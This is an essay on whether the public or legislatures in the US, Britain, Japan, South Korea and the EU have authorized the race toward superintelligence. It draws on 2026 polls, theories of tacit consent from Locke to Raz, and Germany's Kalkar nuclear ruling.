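People can hold a firm opinion on an issue without it having much influence on their vote if the issue has low salience, meaning that it matters less to them than other issues. Inflation has been Americans' most important issue for four years, and its importance reached a new high in October 2026, according to YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026). At the end of that month, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that voters' top priorities were the economy, health care and the war in Iran. Even people who worry about technology tend to worry more about risks in their own lives than about superintelligence. In a July survey for the think tank Third Way, voters were most concerned about immediate risks to themselves and their families (Whittaker, 2026, *Proceed with Caution*).

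AI almost certainly became a more prominent issue between 2024 and 2026. Major pollsters left it off their lists of issues in 2024, but in 2026 Quinnipiac included it among seven top issues. It is harder to tell how much of the change happened during 2026, because few pollsters repeated the same question about AI's importance.

Polls provide better data on concern about AI than on views on its rapid development. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September it was 53 percent, which Quinnipiac University considered little changed. Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026) found that 27 percent of workers worried that technology would make their jobs obsolete,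 up seven points in a year. General pessimism therefore seems to have leveled off by the spring, while politicians and pollsters were paying more attention to AI.

AP-NORC and Quinnipiac also polled soon after AI company employees issued their warnings and Trump spoke at the United Nations, and such news can temporarily increase worry. But Pew and the AI Policy Institute had finished their surveys in June, and the Future of Life Institute's survey was a year old, so the caution they found can't have been a reaction to September's headlines.

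### Other countries

Americans are unusually worried about AI. In early 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. About half of Americans and Italians were mainly concerned, as were roughly four in ten people in Britain, but only 16 percent of South Koreans. An Ipsos survey in 2024 found that 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent in the United States. Ipsos's Chinese respondents were more urban and educated than the country as a whole, but the gap is too large for that to explain it fully.

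People in countries where AI is more popular may still want rules for it. In a Eurobarometer survey published in early 2025, 62 percent of people in the European Union had a positive view of robots and AI at work, and 84 percent thought workplace AI needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. In Britain, YouGov found in January 2025 that 60 percent would support outlawing AI smarter than humans. ControlAI, which campaigns for such a law, paid for that poll. None of these questions is about the speed of development, so they are only loosely comparable with the American ones. The answers do show that the South Korean or Chinese government could promote AI with much less public unease than the American government.

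### Does policy match opinion?

Political scientists call a match between what the majority wants and what the government does "congruence". They measure it one issue at a time by comparing the majority position with the policy in force. The table does this for federal AI policy in late 2026. The figure on state laws is from *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, a survey of 1,022 voters by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed the moratorium. The figure on other countries is from Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation*.

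| Issue | Public opinion | Federal policy | Congruent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American leadership in AI | 77% think it at least somewhat important | An official goal | Yes |
| Speed of development | 64% think it too fast | The president opposes a slowdown, and no law limits the pace | No |
| Safety standards | 86% would require independent ones | Voluntary commitments | No |
| State AI laws | 59% opposed blocking them for ten years | Congress declined to block them; the president challenges them | Congress yes, president no |
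| Superintelligence | 64% would wait for proof of safety or never build it | Companies may proceed | No |
| Coordinating with other countries on regulation | 51% for, 49% for acting independently | The administration warns against new international bodies | No clear majority |

Federal policy clearly matches public opinion only on leadership, the goal officials mention most. On speed, standards and superintelligence, policy is more permissive than most people want. The result in the last row could change with the wording of the question. When the AI Policy Institute asked about coordinating with allies on standards, 55 percent were in favor and 26 percent were opposed.

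Mismatches like these are common in American politics. In 2012, Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared 39 state policies with public opinion in each state and found that the two matched only about half the time. Three mismatches on AI therefore don't show that AI policy is unusually undemocratic. Lax and Phillips also found that policy followed opinion more closely on issues the public paid attention to, so the gap on AI may narrow if people pay more attention to it.

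Policy can also match public opinion by accident. The federal government has no rule against superintelligence mostly because Congress hasn't acted. If the public had happened to favor having no rule, Congress still wouldn't have been following public opinion.

### A poll is not a veto

The Future of Life Institute concluded from its survey that the public's preference for oversight "signals a clear mandate for policymakers and industry leaders". Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said in the announcement of a campaign for a prohibition, "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK" (Future of Life Institute). He took the institute's survey to show that the public did not approve.

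Aguirre has a point about the companies, but answers to a questionnaire are not a decision about superintelligence, and neither were votes for Trump. The 2,000 adults who took part didn't have to weigh a ban against its drawbacks, nobody had picked them to decide, and they could not have known that anyone would treat their answers as binding. Treated as decisions, poll answers can also contradict each other. In the same AI Policy Institute survey, respondents favored forbidding superintelligence by 63% to 17% and permitting it under safety standards by 66% to 21%.

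Representatives may also have good reasons to go against the majority. In 1965 British members of Parliament suspended the death penalty for murder, although polls found that most of the public wanted to keep it. Few people now think they lacked the authority. They debated the question, voted under their own names and faced the voters again the next year. Congress could decide in the same way to let companies build superintelligence despite the polls. It could defend that decision, but it could not claim that the public agreed.

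Polls are most useful for testing the claim that the public has endorsed a fast race to superintelligence. That claim is partly about what people think, and the best available evidence suggests that most Americans do not support such a race. Officials can still argue that they know better, or that China leaves them no choice. Even if opinion reversed next year and 64 percent wanted AI to develop faster, the companies would have public support but still no permission from anyone with the power to grant it.

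## Does public acquiescence amount to tacit consent?

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, but few of them do anything about it, and many use it. More than a billion people worldwide now use AI products. A defender of the AI race can argue that behavior is better evidence than survey answers, and that the public has accepted AI by using it and by not resisting the government's promotion of it. This argument relies on tacit consent, which is consent shown by conduct or silence. Philosophers used the idea to explain why people should obey governments they had never expressly agreed to, but it is much harder to apply to a technology that nobody has built yet.

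### Locke's traveler

The classic argument for tacit consent is in John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Locke believed that people are naturally free and that only their own consent can put them under a government. Hardly anyone had expressly consented, so he argued in section 119 that people consent tacitly by enjoying anything within a government's territory. A landowner consents to the laws in this way, and so does someone who takes a room for a week or is "barely travelling freely on the highway".

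Locke's view that using a road gives tacit consent might extend to using a chatbot, but that consent only obliges the traveler to obey the law while he is there. In section 122 Locke adds that living quietly in a country, under its protection, doesn't make someone a member of its political society. Membership takes an express promise, so a foreigner could live there all his life and remain a foreigner. Locke also argues that a government may not raise taxes without the consent of the majority or their representatives. Using the highway therefore doesn't amount to agreeing to a new tax, let alone approving every project the government favors.

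Locke also allowed tacit consenters to leave. According to section 121, their duty ends when they give up what they were enjoying, and they can then join another country or found a new one on empty land. Someone who dislikes a chatbot can likewise close their account. But if superintelligence is as dangerous as Senator Sanders fears, nobody could escape the danger by closing an account or moving abroad.

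### Hume's sleeping passenger

In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume doubted that living in a country showed consent even to its government. He asked whether a poor laborer who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages is free to leave. We might as well claim, he wrote, that a man freely accepts a captain's authority by staying on a ship, although others carried him aboard while he slept and he would drown if he left.

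Hume's rule is that people can give implied consent only if they think the matter depends on their choice. This is a problem for officials who describe the AI race as unavoidable. If House Speaker Mike Johnson convinces people that competition with China rules out a moratorium, he can't also treat their silence as consent.

Hume applied the same reasoning to the revolution of 1688, which replaced one English king with another and which many of his readers celebrated. By his count, a majority among seven hundred people made that decision for nearly ten million. He had no doubt that most of the ten million "acquiesced willingly", but they had no say in it. Public contentment with the AI race would likewise be useful evidence that people didn't mind the decision, but it wouldn't show that they had made it.

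### Any objections?

Silence can be real consent. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, Simmons (1979) gives the example of a chairman who tells his board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks, "Any objections?" Nobody speaks. The members have consented as fully as if they had shouted "aye", and they now have a duty to come on Tuesday. Simmons lists five conditions that must hold for silence to count as consent.

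Tacit consent requires people to know that the situation calls for their consent. The chairman made this obvious by asking, but no American official has asked the public a comparable question about superintelligence. Even for ordinary data centers, residents may not know enough to object. In *Briefing 09/24/2026*, Data Center Watch (2026), which tracks local opposition and sells reports on it, describes growing concern about undisclosed project terms and nondisclosure agreements.

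People must also have a definite period for objecting and know how to object. The nearest equivalent was the White House's request for comments on its AI Action Plan, but most people who didn't reply had probably never heard of it, so their silence doesn't show what they thought.

The end of that period must be clear as well. The White House stopped taking comments on a fixed date. But companies release one model after another, and nobody has announced when it will be too late to object. There may be such a moment for superintelligence, because people could lose the ability to stop it, and they might not notice when that happened.

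Simmons's other two conditions are easier to satisfy. First, objecting must be reasonably easy. Americans can write to a representative or sign a petition in minutes. Stopping a company is much harder, but Simmons requires only an easy way to express dissent. Second, the consequences of objecting must not be extremely harmful, as they would be if the chairman had objectors dismissed and imprisoned. Americans can usually criticize AI in public without serious risk, although a worker who refuses to use it might lose a job.

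Simmons requires all five conditions for tacit consent. Dissent about AI is fairly easy and safe, but nobody has asked the public for permission, set a period for refusing or said when that period would end. People may therefore be silent only because they don't realize that anyone will treat their silence as consent.

A defender could object that this test is too strict. Simmons doubts that even voting is normally a sign of consent, since many people vote without intending to consent to anything. If nearly every government fails the test, failing it doesn't set AI apart. This objection is fair when the test is used to judge governments, but they also rely on elections, a constitution and laws that representatives voted for. No legislature is known to have voted on superintelligence, so any permission would have to come from silence alone.

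Other philosophers have proposed standards that are easier to meet. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, reads Locke as treating tacit consent as a reasonable presumption that people actually consent, which contrary evidence can defeat. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, defines it as the absence of active dissent and argues that it could be a key part of a government's legitimacy. On either view, the defender's case depends on how much dissent there is.

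### What using AI shows

People who use an AI product show that they find it worth the price and the trouble. They are judging an existing product with its current risks. Superintelligence would be a different product with different risks, so using today's products doesn't mean agreeing to it, even if the same company is planning to build it.

AI companies can spend subscription revenue on training new models, so customers help to pay for those models. A subscriber who knows this bears some responsibility for the result, much as an airline passenger does for the airline's emissions. But contributing to something isn't the same as authorizing it, and the same passenger may vote for stricter limits on emissions.

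The philosopher Joseph Raz required less for consent than Simmons did. *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent* describes his example of a park with a notice that everyone who enters must follow certain rules. Visitors usually go in to enjoy themselves, without intending to take on a duty. Raz's test for consent is whether people believe that their act will change what someone else may or must do, that it will do so because they believe this, and that observers will understand it that way.

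Even by Raz's standard, using a chatbot isn't consent to building superintelligence. Someone who clicks "I agree" on a chatbot's terms of service could meet the standard, and would then have consented to those terms. But hardly anyone who asks a chatbot for a recipe thinks this gives a company permission to build superintelligence, and an observer wouldn't think so either.

Some of the billion users also had little choice. Employers require some people to use AI, and companies have built it into search engines and office software that people already relied on. Superintelligence would affect all of the world's more than eight billion people, so even if every user had consented to it, most people would not have.

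### How quiet the public has been

The public has spoken out in 2026, although most organized opposition concerns data centers. *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) reports that the number of opposition groups had roughly doubled to 833, across 49 states. The figures below for blocked or delayed projects come from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), and those for ballot measures come from Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026).

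| Form of dissent | Scale | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| Local opposition, January–March 2026 | At least 75 projects blocked or delayed, worth about $130 billion | Data centers |
| Local opposition, April–June 2026 | 45 projects blocked or delayed, worth $68 billion | Data centers |
| Local ballot measures, November 3 | Voters favored limits in 40 of 41 | Data centers |
| Petition to prohibit superintelligence | 134,015 signatures | Superintelligence |
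| US walkout, October 20 | Rallies in 50 cities and campuses | Rapid AI development |
| London march, November 21 | Between several hundred and about a thousand people | The most advanced AI |
| San Francisco lawsuit, November 12 | Four nonprofits against five companies | New AI models |

On November 3, voters approved five complete bans on data centers and twelve partial ones. They also rejected all seven nonbinding measures that would have expressed support for data centers, five of them in Illinois. These seven votes are about as close as American politics has come to putting the chairman's question to voters, and most voters objected.

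The data center votes show that the public has not quietly accepted the AI build-out. But as in Wilmington, voters were objecting to buildings. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, attributes the results to worries about electricity costs, local control and the rapid growth of AI infrastructure.

Opposition aimed at AI itself is smaller. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition that would last until there is "strong public buy-in", among other conditions. The Future of Life Institute lists 134,015 signatures, while the petition's page showed 71,390, apparently an older count. Even the higher number is tiny next to a billion users, although most users have probably never seen the petition. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has backing from organizations that seldom campaign together, including the American Federation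 of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Team Human's petition for a global slowdown, *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, advertises the support of online creators with more than 300 million subscribers, but those subscribers have not necessarily signed it.

Street protests have mostly been small. On October 20, activists held rallies across the country to demand a freeze on AI development. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) counted about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office, where one sign read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech". Irreplaceable, the group that organized the rallies, had formed only in August. Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* put attendance at a November march in London in the hundreds, while CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* put it at about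 a thousand.

The most ambitious challenge is a lawsuit that Irreplaceable's education fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI filed on November 12 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They want a California judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The nonprofits argue that the companies have broken the state's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with property such as computer systems. They also claim they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. As recently as September, the Alliance for Secure AI had wanted something more measured than the Sanders–Casar bill.

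State governments have sued too. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that the request was still pending in mid-November. In October, eight other states sued OpenAI, seeking, among other things, an order against self-improving AI unless the company can ensure that the AI is aligned with human values.

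None of these suits shows that the public wants a halt, since the nonprofits represent only themselves and a judge would be deciding what the law allows. But the suits are active dissent, from state governments as well as campaigners. Anyone arguing for tacit consent has to account for this dissent if they rely on Davis's presumption of consent, or explain why this much is too little to count if they rely on Cíbik's definition.

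### What silence is evidence of

The best defense of the tacit view is more modest than Locke's. The United States has free speech and regular elections, and officials promote AI openly. If people strongly objected to AI companies, they could organize, as opponents of data centers have done in nearly every state. But only about two dozen people turned up to protest at OpenAI, so most Americans can probably live with AI companies for now.

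The difficulty of organizing large groups also explains part of the difference. People who live near a proposed data center will notice the noise, so each has a good reason to attend the hearing. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups often fail to organize even when every member would benefit, because each can leave the work to others. The possible harms of superintelligence are spread across everyone, and no town council can vote to prevent them. Hume noticed a related problem under usurpers, whose subjects may all want them gone without knowing that the others agree. Opinion polls give Americans less excuse for that kind of ignorance, but a person who worries about superintelligence may still feel alone.

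The public may tolerate AI, but tolerance, consent and obligation are different things. For example, a nurse who uses a chatbot at work and has never been to a protest tolerates AI in the sense that she puts up with it. That describes only her behavior, which may change next month if her electricity bill goes up.

If the nurse had consented to superintelligence, she would have given its builders a new right to proceed and taken on a duty not to interfere. Simmons stresses that consent is an act, whereas approval is only an attitude, so she could be enthusiastic about superintelligence without having authorized it. He also allows that behavior can suggest what someone would have agreed to if asked, but when pollsters asked, most people wanted AI companies to slow down.

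The nurse has obligations whether or not she consented to anything. She has to pay for a subscription she ordered, and she may not damage a data center, even one she voted against. Simmons points out that people can take on duties by joining in, as baseball players do when they accept the umpire's calls, but he bases such duties on fairness or gratitude, not consent. Locke wanted this kind of conclusion about obligation, since he was trying to show why a traveler should obey the law. The nurse can obey every law that protects AI companies and still sign a petition to stop them without breaking any agreement she has made.

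## Are AI strategies better authorized in parliamentary systems?

A parliament's silence might show more about whether people have authorized AI than the public's silence, which shows little. In a parliamentary system, the government has to resign or call an election if a majority of the legislature votes no confidence in it. An American president is elected separately and serves a fixed term, which Congress can cut short only by impeachment and a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A defender of the British or Japanese AI strategy can therefore argue that it is better authorized than Trump's, because legislators who disliked it could have removed the ministers behind it.

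### Two elected rivals

The classic account of this difference is *The Perils of Presidentialism* (1990), by the political scientist Juan Linz. Voters in a presidential system elect both the president and the legislature, so each can claim to speak for the people. When they disagree, Linz argued, no democratic principle settles which is right. A president may also mistake his own supporters for the people as a whole, and it is hard to remove him before his fixed term ends. In a parliamentary system, voters elect only the legislature, and the government's right to rule depends on the legislature's support.

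The American dispute over state AI laws fits Linz's description well, because it set an elected Senate against an elected president. The Senate voted 99–1 against blocking those laws, and five months later Trump ordered his attorney general to challenge them in court.

Linz was mainly trying to explain why presidential democracies so often collapse, and his argument applies less neatly to the United States, which he called "quite exceptional" in a reply to critics later the same year (Linz 1990). One of those critics, Donald Horowitz, objected that a prime minister can preside over winner-take-all politics too. Linz had pointed out that Salvador Allende won six years as president of Chile with about 36 percent of the vote, a share that would usually force a party leader in a parliament to find partners. But Britain's Labour Party needed no partners in 2024, when it won about 34 percent of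 the vote and 63 percent of the seats in the House of Commons.

### What each legislature voted on

| | Main policy | Legal form | What legislators voted on | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | AI Opportunities Action Plan, January 2025 | Policy paper | Nothing on the plan itself | Short debates in the House of Lords; a bill to ban it, which the government opposes |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act, May 2025 | Statute | The Act, in both chambers | The Act does not mention it |
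| European Union | AI Continent Action Plan, April 2025 | Policy paper, with separate regulations on supercomputers | National ministers voted on the supercomputer rules after consulting the European Parliament | Proposals for a law, none adopted |
| South Korea (presidential) | AI Basic Act, December 2024 | Statute | The Act, by 260 votes to 1 | The Act does not mention it |

Britain's plan is the closest match to Trump's. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote it for the government, and ministers took up all 50 of his recommendations the day they published it. They promised to increase the country's public computing power for AI twentyfold and to create special zones for data centers. Members of Parliament (MPs) could question the technology secretary about the plan but did not vote on it.

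Labour could point to its 2024 manifesto, which supported the AI industry and new data centers. But the manifesto also promised binding regulation of the handful of companies that build the most powerful models, and two years later the government had no bill to do this. In September 2026 a committee of members from both houses was still demanding a comprehensive AI law, according to The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026). Voters who chose Labour for its whole AI policy got the promotion without the regulation, even though Labour had a majority.

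Parliament did vote on one related subject. In 2025 the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, repeatedly tried to amend a data bill to make AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they had used. The Commons rejected each attempt, and the bill became law that June without the requirement.

Japan's AI Promotion Act puts the prime minister in charge of a new AI headquarters and requires a national plan, but it contains no penalties for companies. The governing coalition had lost its lower house majority in October 2024, so it needed opposition votes to pass the bill there. The vote is therefore better evidence of what legislators wanted than a vote Britain's Labour government could win by itself. The cabinet approved the plan in December 2025 without putting it to parliament.

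South Koreans elect their president separately from the legislature, for a fixed five-year term, so by Linz's reasoning South Korea should have the same problem as the United States. It had an extreme form of that problem when the National Assembly impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol for declaring martial law. Yet twelve days later, the Assembly passed the AI Basic Act almost unanimously. The law supports the industry and also requires developers of the largest models to manage their risks.

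The European Parliament can dismiss the European Union's executive, the European Commission, by a two-thirds vote, although the Union isn't a parliamentary state. In its 2025 plan, the Commission promised a network of "AI factories" and up to five much larger "gigafactories" for training frontier models. National ministers had authorized the AI factories in 2024 by amending the Union's supercomputing program. They had to ask for the European Parliament's opinion but did not need its consent. The Parliament did have a full vote on the AI Act, the Union's main law regulating AI, and approved it by 523 to 46. It therefore had more say over restrictions on AI than over public supercomputers for developing it, apart from its vote on the Union's annual budget.

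### Britain's supposed ban on superintelligence

None of these legislatures decided whether anyone should build superintelligence. In October 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that no country had a law specifically about superintelligence. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had nevertheless just said at a Labour Party conference event that Britain had effectively banned it, because the country lacks the energy and data centers to build one and its copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

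But a few weeks earlier, on September 7, the same minister had told the Commons in a written statement that Britain should be a country that "develops, deploys, and benefits from the most advanced AI" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). It is hard to see how the government can want companies to develop the most advanced AI in Britain and also believe that doing so is against the law.

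Breese reported that John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Tech Policy Press that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer can train a model on material it owns or has licensed. If it uses other people's work without permission, the owners may sue, but prosecution is unlikely. Legislators also had other things in mind when Parliament passed the main copyright statute in 1988 and when America passed its research law in 2020, so the first should not be read as a decision against superintelligence, or the second as a decision in favor of it.

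The day after Narayan's written statement, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, that would settle the question. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the bill covers systems that could seriously damage national security because they can displace or get around the human authorities meant to control them. Developing one would be a crime punishable by large fines or prison, and the government would have to seek a worldwide ban.

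More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government said the bill was the wrong approach. Bills the government opposes usually fail, because ministers control most of the Commons' time. Bills from individual MPs get a few Fridays a year, and if the House runs out of time to debate one, a single MP can stop it from going further by objecting. The Commons scheduled Sobel's bill for Friday, November 13, but neither chamber is known to have voted on the ban itself.

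### A farmer and a fast breeder

In a case about a nuclear reactor, Germany's Constitutional Court explained in unusual detail when a parliament must decide something itself. Section 7 of Germany's Atomic Energy Act requires a license to build a nuclear plant, and officials may grant one only if the builder has taken every precaution that current science and technology make necessary. On December 18, 1972, officials issued a first partial permit for a fast-breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. A fast breeder can produce more fuel than it consumes, but that fuel is plutonium, which can also be used in nuclear weapons.

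A farmer who owned land within a mile of the site sued to stop the project. He lost in the local administrative court, but the appeals court judges thought that, with so much at stake, parliament should have written more concrete rules for fast breeders. *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act* (1978) summarizes what seems to be their reasoning, that section 7 violated the separation of powers, parliamentary democracy and the rule of law by letting officials license fast breeders. The appeals court referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

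The Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) begins by rejecting the idea that parliament must make every important decision. The constitution leaves some far-reaching political choices to others, such as the chancellor, who sets general policy. The judges added that the executive doesn't lack democratic legitimacy merely because voters directly elect only members of parliament.

The judges then set out what German lawyers call the essential-matters doctrine. The legislature must make the crucial decisions in fundamental areas itself, above all where the state regulates basic rights, and may not leave them to officials. How much it must decide depends on the subject and on how deeply the regulation affects people's lives. The judges held that the legislature had to decide whether to permit nuclear energy at all, because of the decision's effects on citizens' freedom, equality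 and general living conditions.

But the judges also held that parliament had already made that decision when it passed the Atomic Energy Act, and that the Act covered fast breeders even though legislators had not yet examined the technology and its consequences. They found that the Act regulated licensing in enough detail, and they saw an advantage in its open wording. Because officials had to apply the latest scientific knowledge, safety standards would rise as the science improved, whereas fixed rules would go out of date. Officials also had to require a lower probability of an accident where the possible harm was greater.

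The judges were reassured that Kalkar was only a prototype. The government's approval did not commit the country to industrial use of fast breeders, a decision that was at least a decade away. If unforeseen developments cast doubt on parliament's original choice, the constitution might oblige legislators to reconsider it. Until then, the judges would not substitute their own predictions for those of politicians.

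The German parliament, the Bundestag, later did more than the court had required. It reserved for itself the decision on whether the finished reactor could start, and voted to allow it in 1982. Builders completed the plant in 1985, but it never ran because the party governing the surrounding state had turned against nuclear power and would not grant the operating license. *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte* dates the end of the project to March 1991.

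### What the Kalkar rule would ask of AI

If the German government wanted to build a superintelligence in a state computing center, the Bundestag would almost certainly have to pass a law first, because the effects on citizens could be at least as far-reaching as those of nuclear power. A strategy like Britain's, which ministers issued on their own authority, would not be enough.

The law could be quite general, though. If a statute on nuclear energy could cover a type of reactor that legislators hadn't studied, a statute on advanced AI might cover superintelligence without naming it. The Kalkar rule is therefore less demanding than the five-part yardstick, which requires both a decision about a specific object and adequate information.

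Even so, Japan's AI Promotion Act would be a poor substitute for Germany's Atomic Energy Act, which let officials refuse a license, as they eventually did for the Kalkar reactor. The Japanese act encourages AI without giving anyone a comparable power.

The court's point about prototypes is also difficult to apply to superintelligence. A country can build one experimental reactor and watch how it behaves before deciding whether to build twenty, but a prototype superintelligence could itself cause a disaster.

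The legal test for public funding would probably be much easier to meet. German courts have generally accepted a budget line as a sufficient basis for a subsidy, so the government could help pay for a data center without a special law on what companies train there. Even with the Kalkar rule, German voters would then have much the same problem as American voters, whose legislators vote on AI as one item in a large budget.

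The rule mostly does not apply to private development, because it limits what the state may do without a statute. The farmer could challenge the reactor only because it needed an official permit. A company that trains a frontier model in Germany has duties under the EU's AI Act but does not need a license to begin, so a worried neighbor would have no permit to challenge.

A citizen might get around this by arguing that the Bundestag is obliged to regulate private AI companies, since the judges said that every organ of the state, including the legislature, has a duty to try to recognize dangers in time and counter them. But the judges left uncertain risks to the politicians, so the citizen would probably lose unless the danger had become much clearer. Winning would also do nothing about companies training models in California.

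### Does keeping ministers in office approve their AI policy?

The best general argument for parliamentary systems is that ministers always need parliament's confidence to stay in office, so parliament continually renews its permission for them to govern. By this argument, the AI Action Plan didn't need its own vote to be authorized, because MPs could have removed the government over it at any time and chose not to.

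In Britain, however, this confidence mostly means that MPs have not objected. Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 without a general election or a vote in the Commons. DW (2026) explained that Labour's large majority made its leader prime minister automatically. He was the only candidate, and 379 of the 403 Labour MPs had nominated him, according to PBS's *Andy Burnham is declared leader of UK's Labour Party* (2026). Those nominations show whom Labour MPs wanted as leader, but they are very weak evidence of what anyone thought about AI. German and Japanese legislators do elect their heads of government, but they too are choosing a person rather than an AI strategy.

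Party discipline weakens the argument further. A Labour MP who disliked the Action Plan could have used a confidence vote against it only by helping to bring down their own party's government, and would probably have lost their seat in the election that followed. The Commons last removed a government this way in 1979. MPs could in theory refuse to fund an AI plan instead, but they last rejected a government spending request in 1919.

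The confidence requirement does make it easier to remove a leader. Starmer left office within two years of his government publishing the Action Plan, after a rebellion in his own party. Trump's opponents have no comparable way to remove him before January 2029. But AI does not seem to have caused Starmer's fall, and his successor's AI minister still wanted Britain to develop the most advanced systems. British voters may not get to judge the change of leader until 2029, when the next election is due (The Irish Times' *After decade of chaos, UK’s ruling Labour Party gambles on Andy Burnham* (2026)).

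Parliament's everyday scrutiny is more impressive, though uneven. Ministers have to answer questions, but can do so vaguely. In September 2026 Lord Goldsmith asked what talks the government was holding with other countries on international rules for superintelligent AI. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described Britain's domestic approach and its work with other countries on measuring and understanding AI, but did not identify any talks about rules. A month later a committee said it had no plans to test a regular slot for AI questions in the House of Lords, because existing procedures were flexible enough (UK Parliament).

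The Lords discussed superintelligence well before the Commons gave it much time. On January 8, 2026, Lord Fairfax opened a short debate by calling it the most pressing issue facing humanity (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Three weeks later, Lord Hunt asked whether the government would propose an international moratorium (Parallel Parliament). Short debates end without a vote, and the public elected neither man. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a debate scheduled for November 19 as the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI. The scheduled date was 22 months after the Action Plan.

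The best example of scrutiny came on November 30, when Burnham appeared before a committee of senior MPs. The Labour MP Liam Byrne asked him about companies using AI to improve AI without people involved (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Burnham read out a warning from the government's own AI Security Institute that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. He proposed four principles: human control at every level, transparency about risks, independent checks on developers, and a focus on AI's benefits. Byrne replied that these principles echoed a report his committee had published two weeks earlier.

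An American president doesn't have to face questions like this from Congress, and the exchange suggests that a committee can influence a prime minister's thinking. Burnham explained himself to elected representatives in public, as Mansbridge's account requires. But the committee had no power to approve or reject the principles he announced. In Pitkin's terms, he was accountable for a policy that Parliament had not authorized.

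### The freedom to say no

Linz's argument can obscure an advantage of separating the legislature from the executive. Legislators' support for a policy is better evidence of what they think when they can reject it at little political risk. American senators could leave state AI laws in force, and Congress could refuse Trump's proposed cuts to the National Science Foundation, without threatening his job. British MPs from the governing party are less free to reject a policy while keeping the government, because their leaders treat a serious defeat as a threat to their own authority.

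A country's record of votes is therefore a better guide than its type of system to whether its representatives approved its AI policy. South Korea's legislature voted on an AI law under a presidential system, while Britain's Parliament never voted on the government's AI plan. The Korean and Japanese votes authorized the promotion of AI in general, though, and like the American research laws, they did not specifically endorse building superintelligence.

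The type of system matters more for how fast a country could change course. If Burnham decided to ban superintelligence and his party agreed, Parliament could pass the law in days, as it sometimes does in emergencies. An American ban would need to pass both the House and the Senate, then get either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. British voters therefore have a quicker way to stop development in Britain, if they can first persuade the government to support a ban.

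## How do AI companies use government backing to claim legitimacy?

As far as the public record shows, no national legislature has decided whether companies should build superintelligence, but a company can benefit from appearing to have official permission. Borrowed legitimacy is standing that a company claims because a government supports or works with it. A company gains it when an official does something for or with the company, the company cites that action, and audiences come to treat the company's project as a public one.

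The first two steps are easy to see with Stargate. Four months after the White House launch, OpenAI (2025) introduced OpenAI for Countries, a program to help other governments build data centers. The announcement began by describing Stargate as "announced in January with President Trump and our partners Oracle and SoftBank". This is accurate, but it lists the president, whose government was not an investor, next to the companies that were. OpenAI added that many countries now wanted "their own Stargates". The evidence for this is OpenAI's own word, but if it is true, foreign officials had begun to see a private construction project as something that nations do, which is the third step.

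### How organizations come to seem legitimate

In *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), the sociologist Mark Suchman distinguished three forms of legitimacy. An organization has pragmatic legitimacy if its audience expects to benefit from it, moral legitimacy if the audience thinks it is doing the right thing, and cognitive legitimacy if the audience finds it easy to understand or takes it for granted.

Government backing can help an AI company gain all three kinds of legitimacy. A foreign minister may expect jobs from a data center. Voters may take a president's praise as official approval. When officials keep describing AI as a race, people may start to think of private companies building ever more powerful models as a fact of life. Suchman considered this last kind especially powerful, because people rarely object to something if they can't imagine an alternative.

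According to Suchman, an organization can gain moral legitimacy by attaching itself to institutions that people already respect. This isn't dishonest in itself. If a new hospital affiliates with a well-known university, patients learn something if the university checks the hospital's doctors. They would learn much less if the university's president had only praised the hospital at its opening.

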